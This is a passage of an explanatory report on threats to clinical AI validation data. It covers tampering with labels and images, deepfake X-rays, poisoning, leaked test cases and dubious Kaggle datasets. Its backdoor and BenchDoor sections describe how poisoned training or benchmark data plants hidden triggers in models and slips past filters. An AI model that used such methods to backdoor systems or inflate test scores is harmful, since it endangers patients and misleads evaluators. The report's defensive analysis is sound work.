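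Those figures concern poisoned systems rather than altered validation data, so they don't directly answer the objection. But one reason for the delay applies to both. If a system mostly fails patients who already receive worse care, staff may blame the existing disparity and never suspect tampering. Abtahi proposes running several different models side by side and investigating any systematic disagreement between them. This might also expose a product that had passed its test on altered labels, since better products would often disagree with it. Nobody has tested the proposal in a clinical trial, and it could produce more alerts than staff have time to investigate.

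The remaining objection, that there are no known attacks, deserves some weight. Abtahi describes the scenarios as projections, "not documented incidents". Karolinska Institutet's *AI's promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026), an interview about that research, says that the article does not claim health care is currently under attack.

How reassuring the lack of publicly known attacks is depends on how likely an attack is to become public. If 20 attacks had taken place, each with a 10% chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.9^20, or 12%, so the lack of reports would be fairly good evidence that there had not been that many. If each had only a 2% chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none would be 67%, and the lack of reports would be weak evidence. Nobody knows the real figure, but it is probably low for altered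 labels, because few organisations compare a validation file with the hospitals' original records after a product has passed.

The absence of known cases is a good reason not to describe attacks on validation data as common, but a weaker reason to leave the files unprotected, particularly since basic protection takes few resources and also catches honest mistakes.

### Who could do it

The people who could alter validation data differ in what they can reach and in the traces they would leave.

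| | Access | Likely motive | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider at a hospital or company | Direct, through ordinary work | A deadline, a bonus, a grudge or a rival's payment | Login and edit records, if the insider can't change them |
| Vendor acting as a company | The system, its outputs and often the whole validation file | Clearance and sales | Mostly in the vendor's own records, plus differences from copies held elsewhere |
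| Data supplier | Images and labels before the buyer receives them | Payment, or repeat business from a satisfied client | Differences from the hospitals' source records, but nothing in the buyer's logs |
| Outside intruder | Only after breaking in | Ransom or sabotage | Network logs, stolen accounts and malicious software |

Insiders have the simplest way to tamper with validation data. Abtahi lists radiology technicians, pathology staff, data analysts and research coordinators among those who could add harmful training data without breaking into a system. Many people in these jobs also handle validation data. But a hospital technician usually can't see the outputs of a system under test, so they could lower a product's score more easily than raise it.

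A vendor that runs its own validation is well placed to improve its score dishonestly. It knows which patients the system missed, gains directly if the system passes, and controls many of the records an investigator would want to examine. This combination should worry a regulator most, although most vendors have strong reasons to be honest, because a product that fails in use brings lawsuits and employees may report fraud. The risk is much lower if an independent organisation holds the labels and does the scoring.

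A data supplier can alter cases before anyone else has a copy. A hash that the buyer computes on delivery won't reveal the change, because it is computed from the altered file. A supplier who invents patients to fill an order may not be aiming for a particular score, but one who knows what result the client wants could choose or adjust cases to favor it.

Free public collections raise a similar problem, since their users may know little about who maintains them. Maertens, Brykman and colleagues (2024) found in *Navigating the unseen peril* that public repositories of medical images range from neglected websites with insecure pages to well-run platforms that take months to accept a submission.

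Outside intruders have the hardest task, though hospital image systems have often been exposed. Maertens and colleagues cite a US government estimate that weaknesses in imaging servers left more than 275 million images unsecured across 130 health systems. An intruder could find patient images on such a server without reaching a locked validation set.

Mirsky and colleagues describe a form of extortion in which an attacker alters a few scans and then demands payment to reveal which ones. This would work unusually well against validation data. A manufacturer with 1,000 validation cases would have to distrust all of them, even if the attacker had changed only five, unless it had a clean copy or trustworthy hashes.

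### What an attacker could change

An attacker could tamper with the labels, the images, the choice of patients or the results. The table shows the smallest change of each kind that would raise the weak classifier from 80% to the 85% pass mark.

| What changes | Smallest change needed | What still looks right | Where the change would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Mark 6 missed patients as healthy | The images and the number of patients | The hospitals' own diagnoses |
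| Images | Make the pneumonia obvious in 5 missed X-rays | The labels and the number of patients | The original X-rays in the hospitals' archives |
| Case selection | Leave out 6 missed patients | Every remaining image and label | The list of everyone enrolled |
| Scores | Change 5 outputs from "clear" to "flag" | All of the validation data | A second run of the frozen system |

Edited images are particularly hard for a defender to detect. If the five patients really have pneumonia, their labels are correct and agree with their CT scans, so an expert who audits the labels will find nothing wrong. The expert would have to compare the X-rays with the originals. An attacker could also leave the anatomy unchanged and add something that reveals the diagnosis, such as a faint mark on every diseased patient's image. This only helps a system that has learned to use the mark, so the attacker would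 also need to influence its training.

Case selection can be hard to distinguish from ordinary research practice. Suppose a company promises to test on 100 pneumonia patients but collects 110. The classifier detects 88 of them, or 80%. The company then excludes ten of the 22 missed cases, citing poor image quality, and reports 88 out of 100. The final dataset has the promised size and contains no false information. To discover what happened, an auditor would need the enrolment list, the exclusion rules and proof of when the company wrote them.

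Someone could change the results without access to the validation data, by editing the file of outputs or typing a different number into the report. Checking the dataset's hash or auditing its labels would not detect this. Repeating the test would expose the change, provided that an independent person had kept the exact version of the system that the company tested.

### Altered scans and synthetic images

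In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues showed that software could automatically make realistic changes to three-dimensional CT scans, which had previously required a skilled artist. They used a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one produces images and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Their program cut a small cube out of a lung scan, blanked its centre and used the network to fill the gap to match the surrounding tissue. A version trained on cancerous nodules added cancer to scans, and a version trained on tiny benign nodules removed it.

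Three radiologists, with two to seven years of experience, then read 80 scans without knowing that 60 were altered. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients whose scans the program had added it to, and found none in 94% of those whose scans it had removed it from. The researchers then explained the attack and gave them 20 more scans, ten of them altered. The radiologists still misread most of the altered scans, but the article reports the rates inconsistently. Its introduction gives 60% for added cancers and 87% for removed ones, while its results section gives 70% and 90%. Both pairs of figures are based on only those ten scans.

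An AI system that had won a major lung cancer competition did no better. The article reports that the alterations fooled the system every time, but the article's detailed results show that it still found cancer in four of the 30 patients from whose scans the program had removed it.

The researchers also checked whether an attacker could reach scans inside a working hospital. With the hospital's permission, they hid a small computer between a CT scanner and the image archive. This took 30 seconds once cleaning staff had opened the doors. They scanned a medical dummy and found that its images crossed the network in readable form. The file format already allowed scanners to attach digital signatures, but the researchers had not seen a hospital archive using them. Within months, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) briefed the health sector on the work in *Medical Device Image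 Tampering* (2019).

The hospital test concerned patients awaiting a diagnosis at a single hospital several years ago. The image experiment is more relevant to validation data because the altered scans came from a public research collection. If someone adds a tumour to a scan but leaves its label as "healthy", a system that spots the tumour will appear to have raised a false alarm. If they also change the label, the scan may become an easy case that raises the system's measured sensitivity.

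By 2026, people could make convincing fake X-rays without specialist software. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), the Radiological Society of North America's summary of a study in its journal, describes a test in which 17 radiologists in six countries looked at 264 X-rays, half of them made by AI. The researchers first showed them a set that included images from ChatGPT and asked only whether they had noticed anything unusual, and 41% recognised that some images came from AI. Once they knew, the radiologists told real from synthetic with a mean accuracy of 75%, compared with about 50% for guessing, and years of experience made no difference.

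AI models aren't dependable detectors either. RSNA reports that four general-purpose models identified the ChatGPT images with accuracies of 57% to 85%. The model that created the images did best but still missed some.

The experiment most relevant to validation data is *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used two commercial image generators to make 1,280 chest X-rays showing diseases such as pneumonia. The generators made half of the images from a written description alone and half from a description plus a real, normal X-ray, to which they added the disease. Four radiologists then judged these images one at a time, mixed with 320 real ones.

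The radiologists recognised 56.1% of the synthetic images made from text but only 34.0% of those built on a real X-ray. Overall, they caught 45.0% of the synthetic images and wrongly called 7.6% of the real ones fake. The researchers then showed them each fake they had missed that was built on a real X-ray, next to a real X-ray of a diseased patient. The radiologists picked out the fake in 79% of cases for one generator and 84% for the other, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Someone checking a validation set would not usually have a matching real image for comparison.

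At these rates, visual inspection would do little to protect a validation set. Suppose 20 of 1,000 X-rays are fakes built on real images. A radiologist would catch about seven and wrongly flag about 74 genuine X-rays, so only about one in 12 of the flagged images would be fake. The real figures could differ considerably, because synthetic images made up 80% of the set in the experiment and all of the real ones came from a single hospital. Wang and colleagues also did not check whether the synthetic images showed each disease correctly, so some might have been poor test cases even though they looked authentic.

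Two smaller studies suggest that results depend on how the images were made. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, two neuroradiologists identified 19.3% of synthetic MRI images but also called 16.7% of real ones synthetic, which is no better than guessing. They labelled most images of both kinds as real. In *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images*, 32 gastroenterologists recognised every image from CycleGAN, an older generator, as synthetic, but only 22.7% of those from a diffusion model, a newer type. They saw only four images of each type, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

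These studies show that a manufacturer can't rule out synthetic images in a validation set by asking a radiologist to review the files. To do that, it needs records that trace each image to a scanner and a patient. None of the studies found synthetic images in a real validation set.

### Why an untouched validation set can miss a backdoor

A system can also be dangerous when nobody has tampered with its validation data. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular input, called the trigger, sets off. Suppose an attacker adds X-rays of pneumonia patients to the pneumonia classifier's training data, each with a small mark in one corner and a label saying the patient is healthy. The classifier learns to detect pneumonia normally unless the mark is present, in which case it labels the patient healthy.

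The validation set can't reveal this unless it contains the trigger. If the mark appears on one X-ray in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that a set of 1,000 contains no examples. Even if the set contains one, the classifier makes only one extra mistake. The classifier's measured sensitivity may be accurate for ordinary patients, and checks on the validation file will pass because nothing is wrong with the file.

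The trigger can be a patient characteristic rather than an artificial mark. In a hypothetical scenario from Abtahi, an insider poisons a pneumonia detector so that it misses the disease in one demographic group. The validation set would include real patients from that group, but perhaps too few to reveal the problem. If they make up three of the 100 pneumonia patients, a classifier that would otherwise detect 90% of cases still detects about 87% and passes a test that requires 85%. Results by subgroup might expose the problem, but with only three patients, the missed cases could also look like chance.

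A buyer who wants to find backdoors therefore has to search for them separately, for example by adding suspected triggers to test images and checking whether the outputs change. This works only if the buyer has a reasonable idea of what the trigger might be.

### BenchDoor

Most research on backdoors assumes that poisoned data somehow gets into training. Wu and colleagues studied why a developer might choose to use it. Developers look for training data that will raise their models' scores on benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare AI models. In October 2026, the researchers described BenchDoor, a family of attacks in which the same data improves a benchmark score and plants a backdoor.

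They tested five scenarios:

- The attacker poisons only the training data, and the developer tests on an untouched benchmark.
- The attacker poisons the benchmark's test set, and the developer trains directly on it.
- The attacker poisons the test set, and the developer trains on reworded versions of its questions.
- The developer does the same but first removes any reworded questions that closely resemble the originals.
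- The attacker controls both sets. The training data contains the backdoor, and both sets contain a cue that gives away the right answer or otherwise favours the trained model.

The researchers tested each scenario on three language tasks with two models, for a total of 30 configurations. The tasks were answering multiple-choice questions, judging whether a message was positive or negative, and answering harmless questions on sensitive subjects. The triggers were simple. In the multiple-choice task, putting the answer letters in brackets made the model choose the first option. In the third task, harmless requests about preventing self-harm or drug overdoses made it refuse to help.

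With 2% to 10% of the data poisoned, depending on the task, benchmark scores rose in all 30 configurations. The attack success rate, the share of new triggered inputs on which the model did what the attacker wanted, ranged from 82% to 100%.

The scenario with an untouched test set most closely resembles a well-run clinical validation. In that scenario, scores rose by 2 to 37 percentage points and the attack succeeded 92–100% of the time. One model's multiple-choice score rose from 61.3% to 63.6%, which would look like a modest, legitimate improvement, but the model chose the attacker's answer 95.8% of the time when the trigger was present.

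When the attacker controlled both sets, the benchmark became misleading. Scores on the multiple-choice and sentiment tasks rose from 53–63% to at least 99% because the wording of the instructions revealed the correct answers. In medicine, a similar problem could arise if one organisation supplied both the training and validation images. If both sets contained the same planted cue, keeping them in separate files would not prevent the problem.

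Rewording the data removed triggers made of rare words or invisible characters, but it almost never removed bracketed letters or triggers based on a topic. Two existing filters also caught few of the poisoned examples, because both flagged text to which a language model assigned a low probability, and the poisoned examples had higher probabilities than normal ones. Wu and colleagues note that filtering in the opposite direction might work. Their figures support this, since reversing the ranking of one filter would have separated poisoned from clean examples almost perfectly. An attacker who expected that check could presumably try to avoid it.

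The gains are less impressive than they first appear. For two of the three tasks, the researchers compared each trained model with the same model before any extra training. This shows that training on partly poisoned data can be better than not training, but not that it is better than training on clean data. In additional tests of one model on an untouched benchmark, the gain shrank as the share of poisoned data increased. A developer who could obtain similar clean data would probably get a higher score by training on that instead.

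There are larger obstacles to applying the results to medicine. Both models were small general-purpose language models with three or four billion parameters, and none of the tasks was clinical. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so they can't say how much the results vary between runs. They also didn't measure whether real developers would adopt the data. When they switched to a training method that teaches a model to prefer one answer over another, the attack succeeded at most 30% of the time.

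Most importantly, the poisoned data has to be used in training, so an altered test set can't plant a backdoor in a model that isn't trained on it. BenchDoor therefore gives manufacturers another reason to keep validation cases out of development and a reason to find out who produced their training data.

### Poisoning in health care

Abtahi reviewed 41 security studies and used them to construct eight hypothetical attacks on health-care AI. Abtahi reports that 100 to 500 poisoned examples can be enough to compromise a system, usually with a success rate of at least 60%. The reported success rate is 70–95% for the type of neural network common in medical imaging. However, these are laboratory results, and many of the imaging experiments used standard collections of everyday pictures rather than medical scans.

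The article claims that whether a poisoning attack succeeds depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. If so, 250 poisoned images could compromise a system trained on a million (0.025% of the total), and collecting more data would provide little protection. The studies behind this claim covered language models with up to 13 billion parameters, and Abtahi acknowledges that much larger ones need further testing.

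BenchDoor suggests that the number of poisoned examples alone does not reliably predict whether an attack will succeed. In the sentiment task, 100 poisoned examples from a large training set were enough for a success rate of at least 99%, but 200 from a poisoned test set produced a rate of less than 8%. Those 200 were repeated or reworded versions of about 50 originals, and Wu and colleagues suggest that they may have covered too narrow a range of text.

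One hypothetical attack could affect training and validation data together. An attacker pays 200 to 500 people to visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and describe scripted symptoms. Software that transcribes consultations adds their stories to the medical record, and a hospital later trains its AI systems on those records. Abtahi estimates the cost at $20,000 to $200,000 but has low confidence in the scenario, which has no precedent.

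If the hospital drew its validation cases from the same records, some of the fake patients would end up in the validation set with the same misleading diagnoses. A system that had learned the attacker's pattern would match those diagnoses and be marked correct, so the attack would slightly raise its score. Validation cases from other hospitals would avoid this unless the attacker had sent patients there too.

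## Unreliable validation data without an attacker

Attacks on clinical validation data remain hypothetical, but researchers have documented many medical datasets that were unreliable without any attack. In the worst cases, nobody can show that the patients existed. The evidence comes from audits of individual datasets, journals' retraction notices and science reporting. Most of it concerns models in research papers, not products that a regulator has cleared.

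Six kinds of fault affect integrity differently.

| Fault | What has gone wrong | Does the data have integrity? |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown origin | No record shows who collected the data, where or how | Nobody can tell |
| Undisclosed synthetic data | A program generated the cases, and the description doesn't mention it | No, even if the author meant no harm |
| Fabrication | Somebody invented cases and presented them as real | No |
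| Duplicates | The same case appears more than once | No, if the description promises separate patients |
| Wrong labels | Some labels disagree with the patients' true condition | Yes, if the labellers worked as described, but the data is inaccurate |
| Outdated labels | Doctors have changed the diagnostic criteria since the labelling | Yes, but the labels no longer match the current definition of the disease |

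Someone who has only the file often can't tell the first three apart. If a teacher generated 5,000 patients for a class exercise and uploaded them without a note, the result could look just like a fraudster's work. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* is unusually open about this problem. Its 1,000 records came from a public repository, and the researchers could not determine whether the records described real patients, imitated real patients or were entirely invented, so they used them only to compare methods.

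Some papers give no origin for their data, and others give too many. *Burt! This bloke won't Kaggle!* (Smut Clyde, 2026), a polemical blog post, quotes a 2025 paper on diabetic retinopathy that attributes its images to three sources. One source, according to the post, contains no data. Another is a collection of only 100 photographs, which the paper reports using for both training and testing.

Labels that were correct when assigned can become misleading if the definition of a disease changes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 validation patients have a disease and a system detects 90 of them. A medical society then widens the definition to include milder cases, which adds 30 patients, and the system flags 12 of those. Its sensitivity under the new definition is 102 / 130 = 78.5%. Measured against the old labels, its sensitivity is still 90%, and the 12 correct flags count as false alarms. None of the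 audits described below measured how often this happens.

### Why splitting a faulty dataset doesn't expose the fault

Researchers often split one dataset at random, with perhaps 80% for training and 20% for testing. This helps to detect memorisation, because remembering one patient's answer doesn't help with a different patient, but it can't detect a fault that both parts share.

Suppose a program generates records for 5,000 fictional patients and assigns a stroke to everyone over 65 with high blood sugar, and to nobody else. A model trained on 4,000 of them learns this rule and predicts nearly all of the other 1,000 correctly. That score accurately measures how well the model learned the rule, but if half of real stroke patients are younger or have normal blood sugar, the model will miss that half. Repeating the test with a different 1,000 patients held out each time would produce similarly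 high scores.

Random label errors usually lower a good model's score. The lower score is a possible sign that something is wrong, but the researchers may conclude that the disease is hard to recognise. If the labellers made the same mistake every time, the model can learn it from the training data and get credit for repeating it on the test data.

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP (2026)* measured this effect outside medicine, in a collection of scanned documents. Its automated method trained a model on the existing labels and flagged those that were implausible under that model. It estimated an error rate of 2.0–6.0% for the test set, whereas human reviewers found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of pages. The automated method identified only 10.5–22.8% of the wrong labels, because the model had learned the labellers' habits.

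A second dataset can expose the fault, but only if it is independent of the first. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a systematic review, recorded which studies had reused the same data so that readers wouldn't mistake repeated tests on one dataset for independent replication. Ten papers reporting high accuracy on the same invented patients provide no more evidence about real patients than one paper does.

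### The stroke and diabetes tables

Kaggle is a Google-owned website where people share datasets and compete to build accurate models. It hosts more than 550,000 datasets, according to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*. *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance* (Gibson, White and colleagues, 2026) examined two that researchers had widely used to build models for predicting stroke and diabetes.

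The researchers checked each dataset against nine items from TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for reporting clinical prediction models. The documentation did not explain when, where, why or how the data were collected. Both datasets scored zero, according to QUT (2026), the Australian university where three of the four researchers work.

The stroke table covers just over 5,000 people and the diabetes table 100,000. According to ERR Novaator's *Inimeste ravi toetavad TI-mudelid põhinevad kohati kahtlastel andmetel*, an Estonian account of a *Nature* news report from April 2026, the Spanish data scientist who uploaded the stroke table attributed it to a confidential source. The Indian data engineer who uploaded the diabetes table declined to name its source, citing privacy.

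The contents also looked wrong. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* reported in May 2026 that the datasets contained thousands of duplicated patient observations and very few missing values. Real records usually have gaps because patients miss appointments or drop out. ERR Novaator adds that the diabetes table contained only 18 different blood glucose values for 100,000 people.

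None of these signs proves fabrication on its own. An uploader could have deleted incomplete records, and two real patients can have identical entries if a table has few columns and rounded numbers. The 18 glucose values are harder to explain, because ordinary laboratory results for so many people would vary much more. Gibson and colleagues conclude that nobody can verify the datasets' authenticity and that researchers should not use them to inform research or practice, but they do not claim that somebody invented the patients.

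The preprint, posted in February 2026, identified 124 papers that had built models on these datasets, and the journal version in June reported 125. Several papers named sources for the data that the datasets themselves did not give. Retraction Watch reports that two referred to clinics in Bangladesh, while others named clinical volunteers, the World Health Organization or electronic health records from the consulting firm McKinsey. These accounts can't all be right, and Barnett, one of the study's authors, said most of the papers were "clearly lying".

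At least some of the papers used the datasets for both training and validation. Smut Clyde quotes a June 2026 retraction notice that gives this as the reason the editors no longer trusted one paper's results. A model tested this way could get a high score without being checked on any patient known to be real.

Some authors defended the datasets by pointing to their popularity. When Gibson and Barnett raised concerns about one paper, its corresponding author replied by citing 25 other articles that had used the same data. The journal retracted the paper in April. In July, according to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement*, researchers justified using the stroke table in a new preprint on the grounds that more than 100 articles had used it. They took that figure from Barnett's research, which had counted the articles to warn people about the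 data.

Kaggle told Retraction Watch that it relies on its community to report where data comes from. A spokesperson called synthetic data on the site "entirely legitimate" and said the datasets were for benchmarking and development, not "primary evidence for medical research or decision-making". The spokesperson also said the two datasets did not violate Kaggle's terms of service. When Gibson complained to Kaggle, a representative told him it was working on ways to make synthetic data more visible.

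This reply is reasonable for a site whose users mostly want practice data, but it doesn't solve the main problem. Synthetic data is harmless for practice only if users know it is synthetic, and Kaggle leaves it to uploaders to tell them. The reply also didn't establish where these two datasets came from.

By July 2026, journals had retracted seven articles that used the datasets, according to QUT. The stroke table was still online, and researchers were still using it, when Retraction Watch reported on the removal of another Kaggle dataset that summer.

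### Did the models reach patients?

Gibson and colleagues found evidence that three of the models had been in clinical use, but the publicly described evidence varies in strength. Retraction Watch describes three examples from the preprint. One article stated that a hospital in Indonesia would use its model, which is only an intention. A second team said it was deploying its model in a local heart clinic. A third claimed that its model had already diagnosed a stroke, but this was the developers' own claim.

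Two accounts of the *Nature* report, ERR Novaator's and Exame's *Modelos de IA para doenças podem ter sido treinados com dados incertos* (2026), state more firmly that hospitals in Indonesia and Spain had used models built on the data. ERR Novaator also mentions a US heart clinic that tried a model on a small group of patients. Neither article quotes a hospital confirming this, and Exame notes that there are no confirmed misdiagnoses. A few models probably reached clinics, but the number of patients affected is unknown. The study's researchers knew of no diabetes model in clinical use.

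There is better evidence that the models were available to the public. The Medical Republic reports that developers had built 11 further models into computer or phone tools, and that two stroke risk calculators were still online. Anyone could have entered their age and blood pressure and received a worrying or reassuring result. The researchers also found a medical device patent that cited one of the models, and Retraction Watch names its holders as the California Institute of Technology and the University of Southern California. The citation does not show that the device uses the model, or that anyone has sold the device.

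The Medical Republic reports that 67% of the stroke articles and 80% of the diabetes articles made practical recommendations. But one author, an Indian computer engineer, told *Nature* that developers often use public datasets to test their methods and that her team had not planned to draw clinical conclusions, according to ERR Novaator.

The models also appeared in 86 review articles, although the researchers found no policy documents that cited the studies. Readers of a review can miss a data problem because they see the published accuracy figures but not the data behind them. Many of the articles in a review can also rely on one website. *The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction* included ten articles that used Kaggle data, three that used electronic health records and two that used disease registries. Kaggle hosts several stroke datasets, so the ten articles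 may not all have used the one that Gibson and colleagues studied.

### Celebrities in a stroke dataset

Barnett and Gibson then found a Kaggle folder called "droopy", which supposedly contained photographs of 1,024 stroke patients with drooping faces. Sylvester Stallone appeared both as Rambo and on the red carpet. George Clooney, Angelina Jolie and Daniel Craig each appeared more than once, often in the same picture. Other photographs showed children and people with Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis not caused by stroke. Smut Clyde adds that the folder included drawings, and that its creator had said the pictures were collected from Google Images for an experiment in image generation.

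In December 2025, *Scientific Reports* published a paper that used this folder and another image dataset to train a system for detecting strokes in real time. Retraction Watch describes the folder as training data and doesn't report where the test images came from. A doctor looking at a drooping face needs to distinguish a stroke from Bell's palsy, but if the test images were held back from the same folder, a system that called both "stroke" would have been marked correct because its answers matched the labels.

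The journal retracted the paper on June 29, 2026. Its notice stated that the dataset could no longer be verified through its original source. It also said that the images appeared to include identifiable faces, with no information about ethical oversight or whether anyone had confirmed the diagnoses.

Kaggle kept the folder online when Barnett complained that it was scientific nonsense. He then used a reverse image search to match four photographs, some of which appeared to show a child, to an old paper in the *Journal of the Canadian Dental Association*. The journal complained about copyright, and by July Kaggle had taken the folder down. Its page now shows only an error message, so researchers who had already downloaded the images can't learn from it why they were removed. At least two other papers published in 2026 used the images. dkNET, an online directory of research resources, now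 carries a warning that names "droopy" and advises researchers to verify Kaggle data before training on it.

### Photographs of autistic children

A larger group of retractions involved a dataset that a retired engineer, Gerald Piosenka, uploaded to Kaggle in 2019. It contained more than 2,900 photographs of children's faces, half labelled autistic and half not. The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications* reports that he downloaded the photographs from websites about autism. Nobody knew who the children were, so nobody could check whether any had a diagnosis. It is also doubtful that their families agreed to the photographs being used in research.

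Springer Nature began retracting papers in November 2025. It planned to retract 38 publications, including conference papers and book chapters, and to remove the text of all but one. The Transmitter found at least 90 publications that cited some version of the dataset, 25 of them in journals from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers.

The Transmitter describes the papers as attempts to train neural networks to tell autistic children from others. It doesn't say how each paper tested its network, but any that held back some of the photographs for testing would have had unverified labels in both the training and test data. If the photographs labelled autistic tended to come from different websites than the rest, a network could also have scored well by recognising their lighting or image quality, without learning anything about autism.

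Kaggle had removed the original dataset by May 2022 for violating its terms of service, but the data remained available because Piosenka put the files on Google Drive and other users uploaded copies. According to Smut Clyde, one copy had grown to 3,374 images. A paper that used a copy could appear to have an independent source. *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset* (Dominy, 2026) contrasts Kaggle with the Manitoba Centre for Health Policy in Canada, whose full-time staff check all new data before adding it to their database.

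### How common duplicates and wrong labels are

The Kaggle cases came to light because someone found them suspicious, so they don't show how often medical datasets are unreliable. Barnett's team is planning an audit of 100 Kaggle datasets to find out. Audits of image collections have the same limitation, since researchers don't choose the collections at random, but they show that serious faults can persist in widely used data.

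The largest number of duplicates was in a public collection of brain MRI scans for recognising tumours. *Does the Quantum Layer Help?* found that 5,895 of the 7,200 images (82%) in the collection's second version belonged to groups of copies, although that version was described as free of duplicates. One group consisted of 83 processed copies of a single slice. Ten pairs of matching images had conflicting labels, and 79% of the test images had a copy in the training data.

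The researchers' first search, which didn't account for mirrored or rotated copies, found matches in the training data for 757 of the 1,600 test images, but the more thorough search found matches for 1,269. None of the original, unaltered test images without a match showed a healthy brain, so removing the copies would have left no way to measure false alarms in healthy people.

*Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* examined a collection of 1,224 microscope images of mouth tissue and found 14 images that each appeared twice, as identical files, once labelled normal and once labelled cancer. The researchers think that somebody copied a block of images into both folders when assembling the collection. A program that always gives the same answer for the same file must get one of each pair wrong, so it can score at most 1,210 / 1,224 = 98.9% on the full set.

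Conflicting records can reveal wrong labels without a new diagnosis. In a collection of knee X-rays from 186 patients with fractures at the top of the shinbone, *Deep Learning for Schatzker Classification on Anteroposterior Radiographs* found four patients (2.2%) whose fracture type in the image file differed from the type in the accompanying spreadsheet, so at least one record must be wrong for each of them. This comparison misses errors that appear in both places, so the true error rate could be higher.

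Validation data often becomes unreliable for mundane reasons. *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits (2023)* traced irrelevant medical images to faulty equipment and test scans, and some duplicates to programs that had downloaded both a picture and its thumbnail. Human graders also make mistakes. In the retinopathy study by Wang and colleagues, the photographs that graders wrongly marked as needing referral most often showed very short-sighted eyes, but 22% showed an apparently normal retina and 10% showed age-related macular degeneration, a different eye disease.

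A published error rate also depends on what counts as an error. *CleanPatrick (2025)*, a collection of skin photographs for testing data-cleaning software, counts a label as wrong only if medically trained reviewers judge it clearly incompatible with the picture. Reviewers agree more often under this definition, but it leaves out subtle misdiagnoses, which may matter more to patients.

*From benchmark to user* audited a system that looks for problems in photographs of the mouth and found duplicates across all three parts of its dataset. The duplicates had no detectable effect on the system's overall score, although the experiment was too small to rule out a modest one. Faults in the labels and the evaluation software, however, did change the reported results.

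### Corrected versions

Some auditors have released corrected data. Ye and colleagues audited MedCalc-Bench, first running an AI reviewer five times on each test answer. Physicians agreed with the reviewer in all seven flagged cases they checked. The researchers published the recalculated answers they were highly confident in, for both the test and training questions. They also suggested keeping questions that nobody can answer from the patient's notes but changing the official answer to "N/A", so that a model gets credit for declining to guess.

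*Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks (2023)* took a more cautious approach to several collections of skin images. It removed an image as irrelevant only if every expert agreed, dropped one image from each confirmed pair of near-duplicates, and published lists of the remaining files. It estimated how many labels were wrong but left them unchanged, because correcting the errors its software had found would have given similar models an unfair advantage. Some diagnoses also came from laboratory examination of tissue, which an expert looking at a photograph has no good reason to overrule.

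Others prefer to leave known errors in place. *DilatedToothSegNet* found obvious mistakes in Teeth3DS, a collection of three-dimensional dental scans, including a large area of gum labeled as a tooth. It kept the data unchanged so that others could reproduce its results and compare new programs with old ones, but recommended that somebody publish a revised version. Keeping the errors is defensible for comparing programs, since all are tested against the same wrong labels, but much harder to defend if a manufacturer uses the score to show that a product is accurate enough for patients.

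## When test cases leak to developers or models

Leakage happens when validation cases, or information about them, reach the developers or the model. Researchers who study language models usually call it contamination. A test is unfair if the system has already learned the answers, even if every label is correct. Leakage breaches confidentiality without altering the file, but the score no longer shows how well the system will do on new patients.

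The size of the effect depends on how many cases leak. Suppose the weak pneumonia classifier catches 80% of new patients but every patient whose X-ray and answer it has memorised. If a share c of the diseased patients has leaked, its expected sensitivity is

c × 100% + (1 − c) × 80%.

This reaches the 85% pass mark when c is 25%, so 25 of the 100 pneumonia cases would have to leak, whereas altering six labels would be enough. But leakage on that scale can easily happen by accident, because whole datasets tend to leak at once.

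### One patient on both sides of a split

In capsule endoscopy, a patient swallows a pill-sized camera that takes tens of thousands of pictures on its way through the gut. Doctors use it to look for bleeding in the small bowel. A single bleeding spot usually appears in many consecutive frames that look almost the same. If researchers divide the frames at random between training and testing, the model can score well by recognising a spot from its training data.

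A few frames are enough for this to happen. Suppose a spot appears in three frames, and each frame has an 80% chance of going into the training data. If a given frame goes into the test set, the chance that at least one of the other two is in the training data is 1 − 0.2² = 96%. With ten frames, it is almost certain.

*Artificial Intelligence Approaches for Gastrointestinal Bleeding Detection in Capsule Endoscopy* (Helal, Regala and Rahman, 2026) reviewed 15 studies of such systems. None reported keeping all of each patient's images on one side of the data split. Six split images or findings at random. One of these six used 13,116 images from 39 patients, about 336 per patient, and acknowledged that the same patients could appear on both sides.

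Four studies also made the mistake of augmenting their data before splitting it into training and test sets. Augmentation adds altered copies of each image, such as rotated ones. One study expanded 226 images to 4,746, about 21 versions of each, before splitting them, so practically every test image would have had a near-copy in the training data.

Thirteen of the studies measured how accurately a system classified frames, and the median was 98.5%. Helal and colleagues point out that the lowest figures came from the tests closest to clinical practice: 90.6% on images from the 39 patients, 93% on a separate clinical video, and 93.4% for a system trained on one public collection and tested on another.

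Leakage would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't show how much leakage inflated the other scores. The systems that scored 93% and 93.4% had scored 95% and 95.7% in their internal tests, and harder images or a different camera could explain a drop of only about two points. The 90.6% figure may itself be too high, since it comes from the study with overlapping patients.

Developers can keep test cases from leaking into training by assigning each patient to either the training set or the test set before doing anything else, and then making altered copies of the training images only. Taking the test patients from other hospitals also keeps the two sets separate, unless some patients attended hospitals in both groups.

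### Public test questions in training data

Language models learn from text collected across the web, which includes copies of medical exam questions and their answers. A model can therefore train on a test without anyone intending it. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) assessed 56 medical benchmarks for language models with MedCheck, a checklist of 46 criteria. It found that 49 (88%) did not address contamination, while 55 gave the public access to their materials.

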